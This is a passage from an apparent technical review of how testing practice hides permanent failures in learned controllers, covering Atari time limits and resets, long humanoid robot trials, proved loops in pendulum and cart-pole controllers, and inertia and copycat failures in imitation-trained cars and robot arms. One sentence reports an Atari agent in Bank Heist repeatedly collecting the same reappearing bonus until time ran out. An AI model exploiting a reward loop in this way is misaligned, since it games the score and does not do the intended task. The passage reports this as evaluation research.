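Common testing practices can hide a permanent failure even when the simulation is realistic. Atari games are the best-documented case. Researchers usually stopped each game after 30 minutes, although *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) used a five-minute limit. Toromanoff and colleagues (2019) point out that the score in an easy game such as Atlantis then depends mainly on the time limit, because the program never loses. They measured scores as a percentage of the distance from random play to the human world record. The mean score of the program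 Rainbow rose from 14.9% with a five-minute limit to 17.1% with 30 minutes and 24.5% with no limit. Programs now play these games much better than in 2019, but a test with a time limit still doesn't show what would have happened afterwards, whether good or bad.

When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit, some games never ended. In BattleZone, and less often in Yar's Revenge, an emulator bug left the game in a state where more than 20 hours of random actions earned no reward and did not end the game. This kind of trap comes from the environment rather than the controller, since no choice of action seems to help. Toromanoff and colleagues found the bug by chance and thought other games probably had similar ones. With a 30-minute limit, the game would have stopped and restarted, and the trap would have looked like a low score.

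A controller's own policy can also trap it. In many games the player has to press a key, usually Fire, to start or to continue after losing a life. A program that never presses it can stay stuck for a long time, even though one key press would restart the game. In Tennis, programs learned not to serve because random play had lost them many more points than it won.

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed replacing the time limit with a limit on time without reward. A game can continue for up to 100 hours, but it ends if the program goes five minutes, or 18,000 frames, without reward. This lets a successful program keep playing and stops a stuck one quickly. The rule has two weaknesses as a test for liveness. First, it ends the game without recording a failure, so the final score may still look respectable unless the tester also counts how many games ended this way. Second, it detects only an absence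 of reward. In Bank Heist, a program found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and collected the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. The five-minute rule would never have stopped this program because it kept receiving reward.

Resets hide traps because they end them. Wan and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand up from lying down, and found that in one run without resets it stayed in a small range of poor positions for a long time, although a way out existed. When each step had a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning the robot to its starting state, the resets moved it out of such positions. In a test with a reset every 1,000 steps, a trapped robot loses at most 1,000 steps of reward before the next reset. If nobody will reset the robot in use, it will be less reliable there than in the test.

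Random actions can have a similar effect. Testers have a good reason to add randomness to Atari games, because the emulator is deterministic and a program can score well by memorizing a sequence of actions. A hundred runs of a deterministic controller from the same start would also be identical. But if a tester replaces 1 in 100 of the sender's actions with a random choice between lowering, holding and raising the rate, a stuck sender raises its rate by accident about once every 300 steps. The rates in its window then differ, so it climbs back to normal. A failure that would be permanent in use lasts about 30 seconds in the test. Random actions can also create failures that don't occur in use. Two random holds in a row can leave three equal rates in the window, such as 90, 90 and 90, and the rule then holds the rate at 90 until another random action changes it.

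Machado and colleagues recommend a different kind of randomness, called sticky actions, in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Toromanoff and colleagues used a 25% chance of repetition at each step. Sticky actions prevent memorization, but they would not free the stuck sender, which would repeat its previous action anyway. They could still break a cycle that depends on alternating between two actions. It is safest to add only the randomness that the controller will meet in use, and to run at least some tests without any randomness added by the tester.

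### Long tests of real robots

Most robot tests have consisted of separate attempts, with a person resetting the scene between them. Tommoro Robotics' *Habilis-β* (2026) argues that this hides what happens when a robot repeats a job and each attempt begins wherever the last one ended. In the company's early experiments, controllers with high success rates in single attempts got worse quickly when they had to repeat the task. The paper's proposed test lasts an hour without routine resets. If the robot exceeds the time limit for one cycle, or an operator has to stop it, the tester records an intervention and restarts the robot.

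In a real logistics task, the company's own controller completed 124 tasks in an hour and needed help every 137 seconds on average. A rival controller, π0.5, completed 19 and needed help every 46 seconds. At about 26 and 78 interventions an hour, a one-hour test was long enough to compare the two, but it would be far too short to detect a rare failure. By the rule of three, a robot that needed no help during that hour might still need it up to three times an hour on average. If a failure occurs once every 28 hours on average, as the sender's does, a one-hour test would have only a 3.5% chance of catching it. A 24-hour test would have a 58% chance, and a 200-hour test would almost certainly catch it.

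In May 2026, the company Figure ran a test of that length, livestreaming its Figure 03 humanoid robots sorting packages. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that Figure planned an eight-hour run and extended it when nothing failed. According to Human Progress' *humanoid robots process 250k packages without failure*, the run reached 200 hours and nearly 250,000 packages without a hardware failure.

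This is impressive evidence about the hardware, but much weaker evidence about liveness. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that the AI model resets a stuck robot automatically and that a faulty robot can leave while another takes its place, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. A robot could therefore get stuck many times without interrupting the run, and a count of hardware failures doesn't measure how often that happens. The packages also went round on a loop, so the robots handled less variety than 250,000 different packages would have given them.

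Figure's next long test was even more uniform. In October 2026, a Figure 03 walked on a treadmill for nine days, covering 348 miles in about 1.2 million footsteps, according to numbers from Adcock reported in Schock's *Dauerläufer Figure 03* (2026). The company wanted to provoke failures, and Schock concludes that the test shows the joints are durable but not that the robot is fit for everyday use. If no footstep failed, then by the rule of three the chance of failure per footstep on a treadmill is below about 1 in 400,000. That bound doesn't apply to a robot that encounters a closed door or a cable on the floor.

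A shorter test in a busier place found problems that a treadmill test could not. In November 2026, six robots from the Chinese company AgiBot worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store, where people put obstacles in their way and shook a container while a robot tried to pick up food. The robots completed 1,730 tasks, but only four of the six passed the company's assessment, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026). During the night, the cleaning robot came across a full trash can, left its route and went out of the store. It may have been able to find its way back, so this isn't proof of a permanent failure. But trash cans ordinarily fill up in a shop, and a simulator that emptied the trash at the start of every episode might never have produced a full one.

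## Can a controller with a high average score hide a permanent bad loop?

Some controllers with high average scores can hide a permanent bad loop. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) searched for the worst long runs of controllers that had good average scores on two simulated tasks. They proved that some of these controllers have loops that go on forever. This was possible because they had the exact equations of both the simulator and the controller.

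### The tasks and the controllers

The first task is to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The controller receives the angle θ, which is zero when the pendulum is upright, and the velocity ω. Every 0.05 seconds it chooses a torque a between −2 and 2, and an episode lasts 200 steps, or ten seconds. At full torque the motor can hold the pendulum only about 24 degrees from hanging straight down, so the controller has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. The reward at each step is −θ² − 0.1ω² − 0.001a², so the best possible score is 0.

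In the other task, a cart with a hinged pole moves along a short track to swing the pole up. The reward is the cosine of the pole's angle, which is 1 when the pole is upright and −1 when it hangs straight down. An episode lasts 500 steps of 0.01 seconds.

For each task, Cyranka and colleagues trained a deep network by reinforcement learning. They then trained a small network, with 10 neurons for the pendulum and 25 for the cart-pole, to copy the deep one. They also used an evolutionary program to find short formulas that approximate the deep network's outputs, and tuned the numbers in these formulas to raise the average score. Engineers like such formulas because a person can read them. One more formula for the pendulum came from earlier work by Landajuela and colleagues (2021):

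a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12 ω) / cos θ + 0.27.

### From a bad run to a proof

Cyranka and colleagues define a persistent solution as a run that stays more than a distance ε from the target for N steps. A persistent periodic orbit is an infinite run that repeats every n steps and never comes within ε of the target. Only the periodic orbit is a liveness failure, because a persistent solution may still reach the target after step N. For example, with one formula as the controller, a pendulum scored −7,527 over 1,000 steps without reaching the target, but it settled upright at about step 1,426.

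The search starts with an evolutionary algorithm, which simulates long runs from a batch of starting states, keeps the states that led to the worst runs, and draws the next batch near them. If part of a bad run almost returns to where it began, Newton's method adjusts the states along it until they form a closed loop to within the computer's precision. An exact loop may still not exist, because rounding errors could make a slow spiral look closed.

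To settle this, let x be the list of all the states in the loop, and let G(x) be the list of mismatches between each state and the one the simulator would produce from the state before it. An exact loop has G(x) = 0. Let x̄ be the approximate loop and A an approximate inverse of the derivative of G at x̄, which is written DG(x̄). The proof needs three bounds:

- Y, on the size of the correction A·G(x̄);
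- Z₀, on the difference between A·DG(x̄) and the identity matrix;
- Z₂, on how much A·DG changes within a distance r* of x̄.

If Z₀ + Z₂ is less than 1 and the distance Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) is at most r*, there is an exact loop within that distance of x̄. This is because the correction step x − A·G(x) then brings any two nearby points closer together, so repeating it leads to a single point, where G is zero.

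The same test works on ordinary equations such as x² − 2 = 0, which 1.414 almost solves. The derivative at 1.414 is 2.828, so A is about 0.3536. Y is then about 0.000214, Z₀ about 0.00002 and, for r* = 0.01, Z₂ about 0.0071. The test proves that a solution lies within 0.000215 of 1.414, which matches the square root of 2, 1.414214. For a 28-step loop of the pendulum, the test has 56 unknowns instead of one.

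The computer calculates the bounds in interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that certainly contains the true value. These ranges widen as calculations build on each other. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (2026) notes that this can happen even where the system pulls nearby states together. To follow one 1,000-step run rigorously, Cyranka and colleagues needed numbers with 163 binary digits instead of the usual 53. The ranges widen much less in the loop proof because each mismatch in G involves only one simulator step.

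The proof shows that a loop exists, but not that nearby runs stay close to it. Cyranka and colleagues argue that their loops must be stable because otherwise the search would not have found them. This is plausible for a loop that many simulated runs end up in, but it isn't a reliable rule, because by their own account the run that recovered at step 1,426 had been following an unstable loop.

### The integration scheme as a hidden test condition

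A simulator moves the pendulum forward in small time steps, and its integration scheme is the rule for calculating each step. The training simulator used the semi-implicit Euler scheme, which updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the angle. The explicit Euler scheme updates the angle with the old velocity. Both schemes approximate the same physics, and few testers would think to test both. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes with each scheme.

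| Pendulum controller | Semi-implicit (training) | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| Small network | −157 | −304 |
| Distilled formula, tuned by evolution | −165 | −659 |
| Distilled formula, tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 |

In the training simulator, the published formula performs as well as the deep network. In the explicit-scheme simulator, it often fails to stop the pendulum at the top, and the pendulum keeps swinging over. Cyranka and colleagues proved that this simulator contains such a loop, 28 steps long. Each step adds a penalty of at least 0.64, so the score falls without limit. The deep network balances the pendulum in the same simulator, so the loop is a policy-made trap. The pendulum also enters the trap from ordinary starting states, or the average score would not have fallen so far.

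One might blame the explicit scheme, which tends to add energy to a swinging pendulum. But the loops that Cyranka and colleagues proved at smaller step sizes suggest otherwise. Multiplying the number of steps in each loop by the step size gives the time the pendulum takes to go round once:

| Step size (seconds) | Explicit: seconds per turn | Semi-implicit: seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.40 | no loop proved (training setting) |
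| 0.025 | 1.38 | no loop proved |
| 0.01 | 1.66 | 2.02 |
| 0.005 | 1.79 | 1.99 |
| 0.0025 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| 0.001 | 1.84 | 1.87 |

Both schemes come closer to the true physics as the step shrinks, and here they converge on a loop of about 1.85 seconds. So the pendulum's real equations probably produce the loop under this formula, and the training simulator was unusual in not showing it. But the controller in these tests also chose a new torque at every step, however short, so the study did not test a controller that acts 20 times a second on a real pendulum.

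Failing to prove that a permanent loop exists at some step size is also only weak evidence that the controller recovers there. If one turn doesn't take a whole number of steps, the pendulum can spin forever without exactly repeating a state, like the vehicle in the first section that circles its goal. When a proof failed for this reason, Cyranka and colleagues let the step size vary slightly until the loop closed.

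They distilled ten formulas of their own for the pendulum and proved that all ten have loops under the explicit scheme, at or very near the training step size. For one of them, the gradient-tuned formula that averages −207, they also proved loops in the training simulator itself, at a step size of exactly 0.05 seconds. This formula has at least five such loops, each 35 to 38 steps long, with a penalty of at least 0.18 at every step.

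This is the clearest case of an average hiding a permanent failure, though the average was also the worst of the five in the table, which was a faint warning. The scores behind it had a standard deviation of 183, compared with 86 for the deep network. A few starts ending in a loop would produce that kind of spread, but Cyranka and colleagues do not report how many did.

### The pendulum that hangs still

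The lowest pendulum score in the study was −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, from a distilled formula in the training simulator. Cyranka and colleagues identify the formula only by its complexity, which matches two formulas, one averaging −207 and the other −165. A pendulum that hangs motionless with the motor off has θ = π and loses π², or about 9.8696, at every step. That adds up to −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, so the pendulum almost certainly hung still for the whole run.

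Both formulas give zero torque when the pendulum hangs still, because sin θ and ω are both zero. Hanging still is therefore a stuck state, but a tiny disturbance is enough to end it. If the pendulum is a small angle δ from hanging, the −207 formula gives a torque of about 2.5ω − 7.4δ. The first term pushes in the direction of motion, as a controller must do to swing the pendulum up. In the simulator's equations, a small swing grows by about 17% per step with this formula and about 15% with the other. A nudge of a millionth of a radian becomes a large swing within about 100 steps, or five seconds.

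The appendix supports this calculation. It does not list the −9,869.6 run among the proved runs, but it has five runs of the −165 formula that start within 0.0002 radians of hanging. All five reach upright within 217 steps, with scores between −837 and −1,409. On a real pendulum, vibration or sensor noise would nudge the pendulum away from hanging, so the loops of 35 to 38 steps are the more serious finding.

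Rest points like this are hard to avoid. *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar, 2026) studies trained networks that turn an object to a desired orientation. It proves that if the network's output varies continuously and the goal is stable, the object must have at least one other orientation in which it stays put. The simplest case is a compass heading. The controller turns left on one side of the goal and right on the other, so its output has to pass through zero somewhere on the far side.

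### What the search found for deep networks

On the pendulum, the search found no stable loop for the deep network and no especially long bad run. The network's worst 1,000 steps scored −426 in the training simulator and −401 with the explicit scheme. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) reports a similar result for a network trained on a pendulum with a different algorithm. That network's simulated runs converged on the upright position. A search can miss a small trap, but this one easily found loops for the formulas.

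For the cart-pole, Cyranka and colleagues did prove that the deep network controller can enter persistent loops, and they believed this was the first such proof for a deep network controller. The loops are mild. In the one closest to the training settings, the pole rocks within 3.5 degrees of upright, so the reward never falls below 0.998 out of a possible 1. The motion repeats every 74 steps, or about 0.7 seconds. The loop counts as persistent because the pole and cart never come to rest within ε = 0.042 of the target, but most users would call the pole balanced. Like the healthy thermostat's cycle, the loop is a liveness failure only if the definition of a good state is strict enough to exclude it.

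The result was more worrying when Cyranka and colleagues halved the step size and used the semi-implicit scheme. The deep network had a high average score of 761 over 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of 18, but the search found a starting state from which it accumulated a penalty of 396,075 over 2,000 steps. This penalty is the negative of the reward plus half the squared speeds of the cart and the pole, so an average of almost 200 per step means that something was moving extremely fast. They could not produce a proof for this run, because the intervals widened too much in a network with layers of 400 and 300 units. They had also switched off the rule that ends an episode when the cart leaves the track. With that rule on, an ordinary test from this starting state would probably have recorded a short failed episode instead of an endless one.

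The small cart-pole network suggests how rare such starts can be. With the semi-implicit scheme at the training step size, its penalty averaged 1,413 over 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of 9,670. These figures are consistent with 99 episodes with a penalty of about 440 and one with a penalty of about 97,000. In that case, a test of 20 episodes would probably have missed the bad one.

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that simpler controllers have more bad persistent runs, and conjecture that robustness increases with the number of parameters. The pendulum results fit this, but the cart-pole results fit it less well. On cart-pole, with the semi-implicit scheme at the training step size, the worst penalty was about 2.7 million for the 25-neuron network but only about 41,000 for a much simpler formula. The comparison also uses only one deep network per task, and the formulas differ from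 the networks in form and fitting method as well as size.

### Extensions since 2023

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of the pendulum loops, but the proof technique now works on much larger networks. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied a language model with half a billion parameters that repeatedly receives its own output as its next input. Its state is a list of 896 numbers, compared with two for the pendulum and four for the cart-pole. Jones used interval arithmetic to prove that this system has loops of two, three and eight steps, and that nearby states converge to them. The pendulum proofs did not establish convergence. The language-model system has no task, so its loops are not liveness failures.

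Jones also found that the way calculations are batched, a test condition even less visible than the integration scheme, can change a model's output. Rearranging the batch changes only the rounding errors, yet it altered the text in 173 of 192 runs where the model behaved chaotically, but in only 7 of 192 where it had settled into a loop.

For controllers of larger simulated bodies, looking for loops may not be enough. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that on walking and running tasks, arbitrarily small changes in the state lead to very different sequences of rewards. A bad run in such a system might continue indefinitely without repeating, and Newton's method would then have no loop to find. *GIFT* (2026) tries to remove this sensitivity by training existing networks further, with a reward for stability from every starting state. It reports consistently better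 stability with no loss of task performance, but a controller that is more stable on average could still have a bad loop.

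## Why do controllers trained by imitation stop and fail to start again?

Controllers trained by imitation often get stuck at a standstill, which researchers call the inertia problem. A car stops for a good reason, such as a red light, and then stays stopped after the reason has gone. In recorded driving, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so a network can predict the driver's action well by linking low speed with no acceleration. When the network drives and the car stops, the low speed leads the network to predict no acceleration, so the car stays stopped.

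### A red light in numbers

Suppose a recording has ten frames a second and includes a 30-second wait at a red light. It contains about 300 frames in which the driver stays put and one in which the driver starts to accelerate. A controller that always repeats the driver's previous action matches the driver in 300 of those 301 frames, or 99.7%. But when the controller drives by itself, it repeats its own previous action, so once it has stopped at a light, it stays there forever.

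The same thing happens if the network outputs a throttle value instead of choosing between two actions. Say the driver sets the throttle to 0.7 when the light changes. A network that relies only on speed must output the same throttle for all 301 frames, because the speed is zero in all of them. The median, 0, minimizes the average absolute error, and the mean, 0.7/301 or about 0.002, minimizes the average squared error. A throttle of 0.002 would not move a car either.

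The camera image shows the light turning green, so the car's network has the information it needs, unlike the invented sender, whose input was the same whether or not the link had spare capacity. But using that information would raise the network's accuracy at this light by only a third of a percentage point.

### The inertia problem in simulated traffic

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, Santana and colleagues measured the problem in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. (Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning.) They trained a network on 100 hours of driving by a hand-written program with full knowledge of the map and traffic, recorded in one town at ten frames a second. The network received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". The speed input makes inertia possible, but without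 it the network could not learn when to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed.

The NoCrash test, by Codevilla and colleagues, has 25 routes, each driven with no traffic, regular traffic and dense traffic. The car fails if it has a serious collision or runs out of time. They attributed a failure to inertia if the car had stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of inertia failures grew with the amount of data. In most scenarios, the networks trained on 10 hours drove best.

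This is surprising, because more data usually helps. Codevilla and colleagues explain that most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, so extra hours add many ordinary frames but little variety. Their appendix shows where the extra data did harm. The table gives results for the routes without traffic, where the car only has to wait for traffic lights. Inertia failures count as timeouts, but timeouts may also have other causes.

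| Test conditions | Success: 10 hours, 100 hours | Timeout: 10 hours, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97%, 96% | 1%, 2% |
| New weather | 99%, 99% | 1%, 1% |
| New town | 66%, 72% | 13%, 8% |
| New town and new weather | 91%, 55% | 4%, 42% |

The extra data did serious harm only when both the town and the weather were new. One possible reason is that the network got less information from an unfamiliar image and relied more on the car's speed, which is a familiar input in any town or weather. This explanation is uncertain, because there were fewer timeouts with more data when only the town was new. The extra data also helped in the training conditions, where the share of traffic lights that the car crossed on red fell from 47% to 27%.

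Chance in training also affects how a controller fails. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other completed more routes but also timed out more, because it tended to stop even when there was no danger. A difference between one 10-hour network and one 100-hour network could therefore be partly due to chance. The rise in inertia failures is better supported, since it also appeared in averages over four training runs.

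To reduce inertia, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This forces it to extract visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space or the state of a traffic light, so it depends less on the speed input. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% without traffic, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck, and the researchers did not consider the problem solved.

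### Causal confusion

Inertia is an example of causal confusion, in which a network relies on something that accompanies the expert's action in the recordings but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose camera image includes the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. It then predicts the recorded driver's actions well but brakes badly on the road, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to rely on the view of the road and drives better.

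De Haan and colleagues tested this on five tasks: a car that must climb a hill, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained one set of networks normally and gave another set the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a small number drawn on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings not used in training. When the networks controlled the task themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the normal ones, or never did. In Pong, the networks with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better than the normal networks but played worse.

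De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in earlier driving experiments by Dequan Wang and colleagues. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one without them. When it controlled the car, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had roughly twice as many collisions and human interventions. A test on held-out recordings can therefore give the worse controller a better score.

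Their remedy is to identify which inputs matter. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train a single network to act on any of these sets by hiding a random selection of inputs during training and giving the network a record of which ones remain. They then let it control the task with different sets of inputs and keep the set that earns the most reward. On the hill and hopping tasks, this identified the right inputs and discarded the previous action within tens of episodes. For the Atari games, they first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and one other game, the method removed the whole loss caused by the extra input.

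Removing the wrong inputs restored performance, which is good evidence that they caused the failures. The method is less useful as a remedy for cars, because someone has to let controllers drive with some inputs hidden and score the results, or ask an expert what to do in the situations they reach. It also needs inputs that separate causes from irrelevant details, which are hard to get from street scenes. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it only in fairly simple settings.

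Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is the right diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier work instead attributes the failure to covariate shift, meaning that the controller's own actions take it into situations that are rare in the recordings. Engineers should change the inputs or the training objective if the network uses the wrong inputs, but if it lacks experience of certain situations, they should collect more data in those situations, which the next section discusses. The red light example fits both explanations, since the network relies on speed and the recordings contain very few moments of starting off.

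Guo and colleagues also describe a form of causal confusion that more data cannot remove. They keep a large robot model fixed and train a small network to correct it, using moments when a human operator takes over. The small network learns to predict the operator's action minus the model's action. If it receives the model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, which leaves it to learn the operator's whole action from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary behavior cloning, so the large model's skill is unused. They withhold the model's action from the small network to prevent this. In a real socket-insertion task, success rose from 10% to 53% after two hours of human data. But this remedy applies only to correction networks, and they describe the wider family of problems, including inertia, as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather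 than a solved problem".

### Copycat controllers

A controller that repeats its previous action is called a copycat, a term from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). It can infer the previous action from a few past images, even if it does not receive that action as an input. For example, if a car has not moved in the last six frames, the driver was probably not accelerating.

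*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple condition for when training favors the copycat. Let ε be the fraction of frames in which the expert's action changes in a way that past actions don't predict. If each such frame counts as an error of 1, the copycat's average error is ε. Training favors the copycat if the controller that would drive best has an average error above ε on the recordings. At the red light, ε is 1/301. A controller that watches the light but misreads it in one frame out of 100 makes about three errors in 301 frames, while the copycat makes one, so training would favor the copycat even though the other controller would get through the junction. Wen and colleagues say the argument is not fully rigorous, partly because a third controller might have a lower error than the copycat and also drive well.

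Their remedy starts with a small network trained to predict each action from past actions alone. When they train the real controller, they give extra weight to the frames this network predicts badly, which are mostly moments when the expert reacted to something, such as a light turning green. If the single "go" frame at the red light had a weight of 30, the copycat's weighted error would rise from 0.3% to 30/330, or about 9%, and watching the light would become the better strategy.

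Wen and colleagues tested this in the dense traffic of NoCrash. Most of their networks received the current image and the six before it. All the networks also predicted the car's speed, as Codevilla and colleagues had proposed. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes with and without the car's speed as an input.

| Training method | With speed input | Without speed input |
|---|---|---|
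| Current image only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Image history | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Image history, extra weight on changes | 43.4 | 36.8 |
| Image history, training to remove the last action | 35.7 | 27.4 |
| Image history, past images randomly hidden | 34.0 | 25.3 |
| Image history, 120,000 extra answers from the expert | 35.2 | 28.3 |

When the controller was given the car's speed, adding past images made driving worse, and the extra weighting only made up for that loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that speed already contains most of what a driver needs from the past in these tests. When the controller was not given the speed, past images helped, and the weighting raised the success rate by 11 percentage points. These figures count all successes, so they do not show how many of the remaining failures were cars that never restarted.

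When Wen and colleagues made the weights too large, the car sometimes failed to stay in its lane because ordinary frames counted for too little. When the network received speed as an input, a standard method that gives extra weight to whatever the network gets wrong succeeded in only 3% of episodes. Mistakes in the recorded actions could also cause trouble, because a copycat can't predict them either, so they would get extra weight.

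*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) builds a network around predicting the change from one action to the next, and reports better results than earlier remedies in CARLA and on simulated robots. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still treats copying as a significant challenge for driving software. It describes recent remedies that hide past positions in half of the training examples or penalize the network for retaining information about past actions.

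### The cost of making a car move

A remedy for inertia can look better than it is if the test ignores collisions. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) measured both inertia and collisions on 100 CARLA routes in each of two towns. The training data came from the first town. A car counted as stuck if it had almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds before time ran out.

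| Controller | First town: stuck, collided | Second town: stuck, collided |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0%, 71% | 0%, 71% |
| Imitation planner (DIM) | 40%, 25% | 30%, 44% |
| Several planners combined for caution (RIP) | 42%, 35% | 43%, 40% |
| Separate speed network, two selected inputs | 6%, 14% | 7%, 31% |
| Separate speed network, all 128 inputs | 4%, 18% | 4%, 38% |
| Separate speed network, poorly separated inputs | 77%, 4% | 68%, 12% |

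The constant-speed car follows the imitation planner's route without ever stopping, which eliminates inertia, but it crashes on 71% of the routes. The controller in the last row has the fewest collisions because it is usually stuck.

Samsami and colleagues' controller, in the fourth row, had fewer failures of both kinds than the ordinary planner. It keeps the planner's route but uses a separate network to set the speed. The researchers compressed information about nearby cars into 128 numbers, then gave this network only the two that best predicted the expert's speed. They credit the improvement to finding the true causes of speed, but their comparison only partly supports this, because a network given all 128 numbers did almost as well. Much of the gain may have come from leaving the car's own speed out of the inputs. Using only two numbers helped more when the networks had to adapt to a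 third town from 100 examples, where the combined rate of stuck and crashed cars was 29% with two numbers and 38% with all 128.

The speed network also had no information about traffic lights. Samsami and colleagues considered this unimportant because there was usually another car in front at the lights. Their results therefore show that a car can learn to start again when the car in front does, but not that it would restart at a green light on an empty road.

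Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, say that speed prediction has a high collision rate, probably because it overcorrects for inertia. They train the network to judge first whether a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle requires a stop, and then to choose the throttle, brake and steering. They also add random noise to the speed input during training, so that its exact value is a less reliable clue. They report that this almost eliminated inertia. But the training needs a record of why the expert stopped each time, which the simulator provides but ordinary recordings of human drivers lack.

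Cultrera and colleagues also found cars that stayed stopped because the network mistook part of the scene for a pedestrian or a red light. The car stays stuck because that part of the scene never changes. Weakening the link between speed and acceleration would not help, because the error is in perception. Cultrera and colleagues distinguished these cases from the inertia problem by examining which parts of the input most influenced the decision to stop.

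Other engineers leave the network unchanged and use a timer to make a stopped car move forward. *TransFuser* (2022) does this after 55 seconds at a standstill, but cancels the movement if a laser sensor detects something just ahead.

### Robot arms that never start

Robot arms can learn to stand still in the same way, because people pause when they demonstrate a task. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four published types of controller to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket. Each recording began with an idle period before the operator moved. These periods lasted a median of 2.8 seconds and made up about 17% of all frames. In the tests, a real arm had 30 seconds to finish the task.

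| Controller | Actions predicted at once | Arm never started |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | 48 | 106 of 110 runs |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | 48 | 15 of 150 runs |
| SmolVLA | 50 | 94 of 200 runs |
| π0.5 | 50 | 0 of 310 runs |
| ACT | 100 | 0 of 300 runs |

The frozen arms were following their controllers, whose commands stayed close to the starting position. For Diffusion Policy, which generates a sequence of actions by gradually refining random noise, the improvement came from removing the idle start. To check that a change in the equipment wasn't responsible, Cowling retrained a network on the original recordings and tested it alongside the new networks. It failed to start in nine of ten runs. Brighter light, closer to the conditions during recording, also helped, but much less. Diffusion Policy networks trained on the original recordings started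 in 16 of 50 runs in bright light and 2 of 50 in dim light.

According to Cowling, the 2023 Diffusion Policy paper argued that predicting sequences of actions makes a controller less sensitive to idle periods. A long enough sequence helps because it includes the moment when the arm starts to move. At 30 frames a second, 2.8 seconds of stillness is 84 frames. A 48-action sequence that begins in about the first 36 frames contains only stillness, while a 100-action sequence always reaches the movement. This would explain why ACT never froze, but not why π0.5, which predicts only 50 actions, never did either.

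The length of the pause also doesn't fully explain why Diffusion Policy froze so often. It carries out 24 actions before planning again. From a random frame of an 84-frame pause, the next 24 recorded actions are all idle about 73% of the time. A controller that reproduced those odds would make about 37 decisions in 30 seconds, and its chance of staying still every time would be around 1 in 100,000. The real arm stayed still in 96% of runs, so the network must have produced idle actions much more often than the recordings justify. Zeng and colleagues attributed their arms' repeated cycles to overfitting, which may be the cause here too.

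Chance in training affected the arms as it did the cars. Four SmolVLA networks trained on the same 200 demonstrations failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of their ten runs. When they started, they were about equally successful. Adding demonstrations did not consistently make SmolVLA better or worse at starting. Some SmolVLA arms took 16 seconds or more to start moving, so a few of those recorded as frozen might have started after the time limit.

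Other developers have removed idle actions too. Cowling reports that OpenVLA, a 2024 robot model that takes written instructions, froze in tests until its developers filtered out actions close to zero. The training code published by the developer of π0.5 also filters idle moments from one large collection of recordings.

Removing pauses from the middle of a task is riskier, because people often slow down just before a delicate movement. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025) studied two-armed robots on nine simulated tasks. The robots idled at some point in 84.9% of failed runs, though idling may not have caused all of those failures. Removing small actions from the training data and making the robot carry out more actions before looking again cut that share to 3.5%. But overall performance often got worse, even after extensive tuning, probably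 because the robot needed some of those small actions for precise work.

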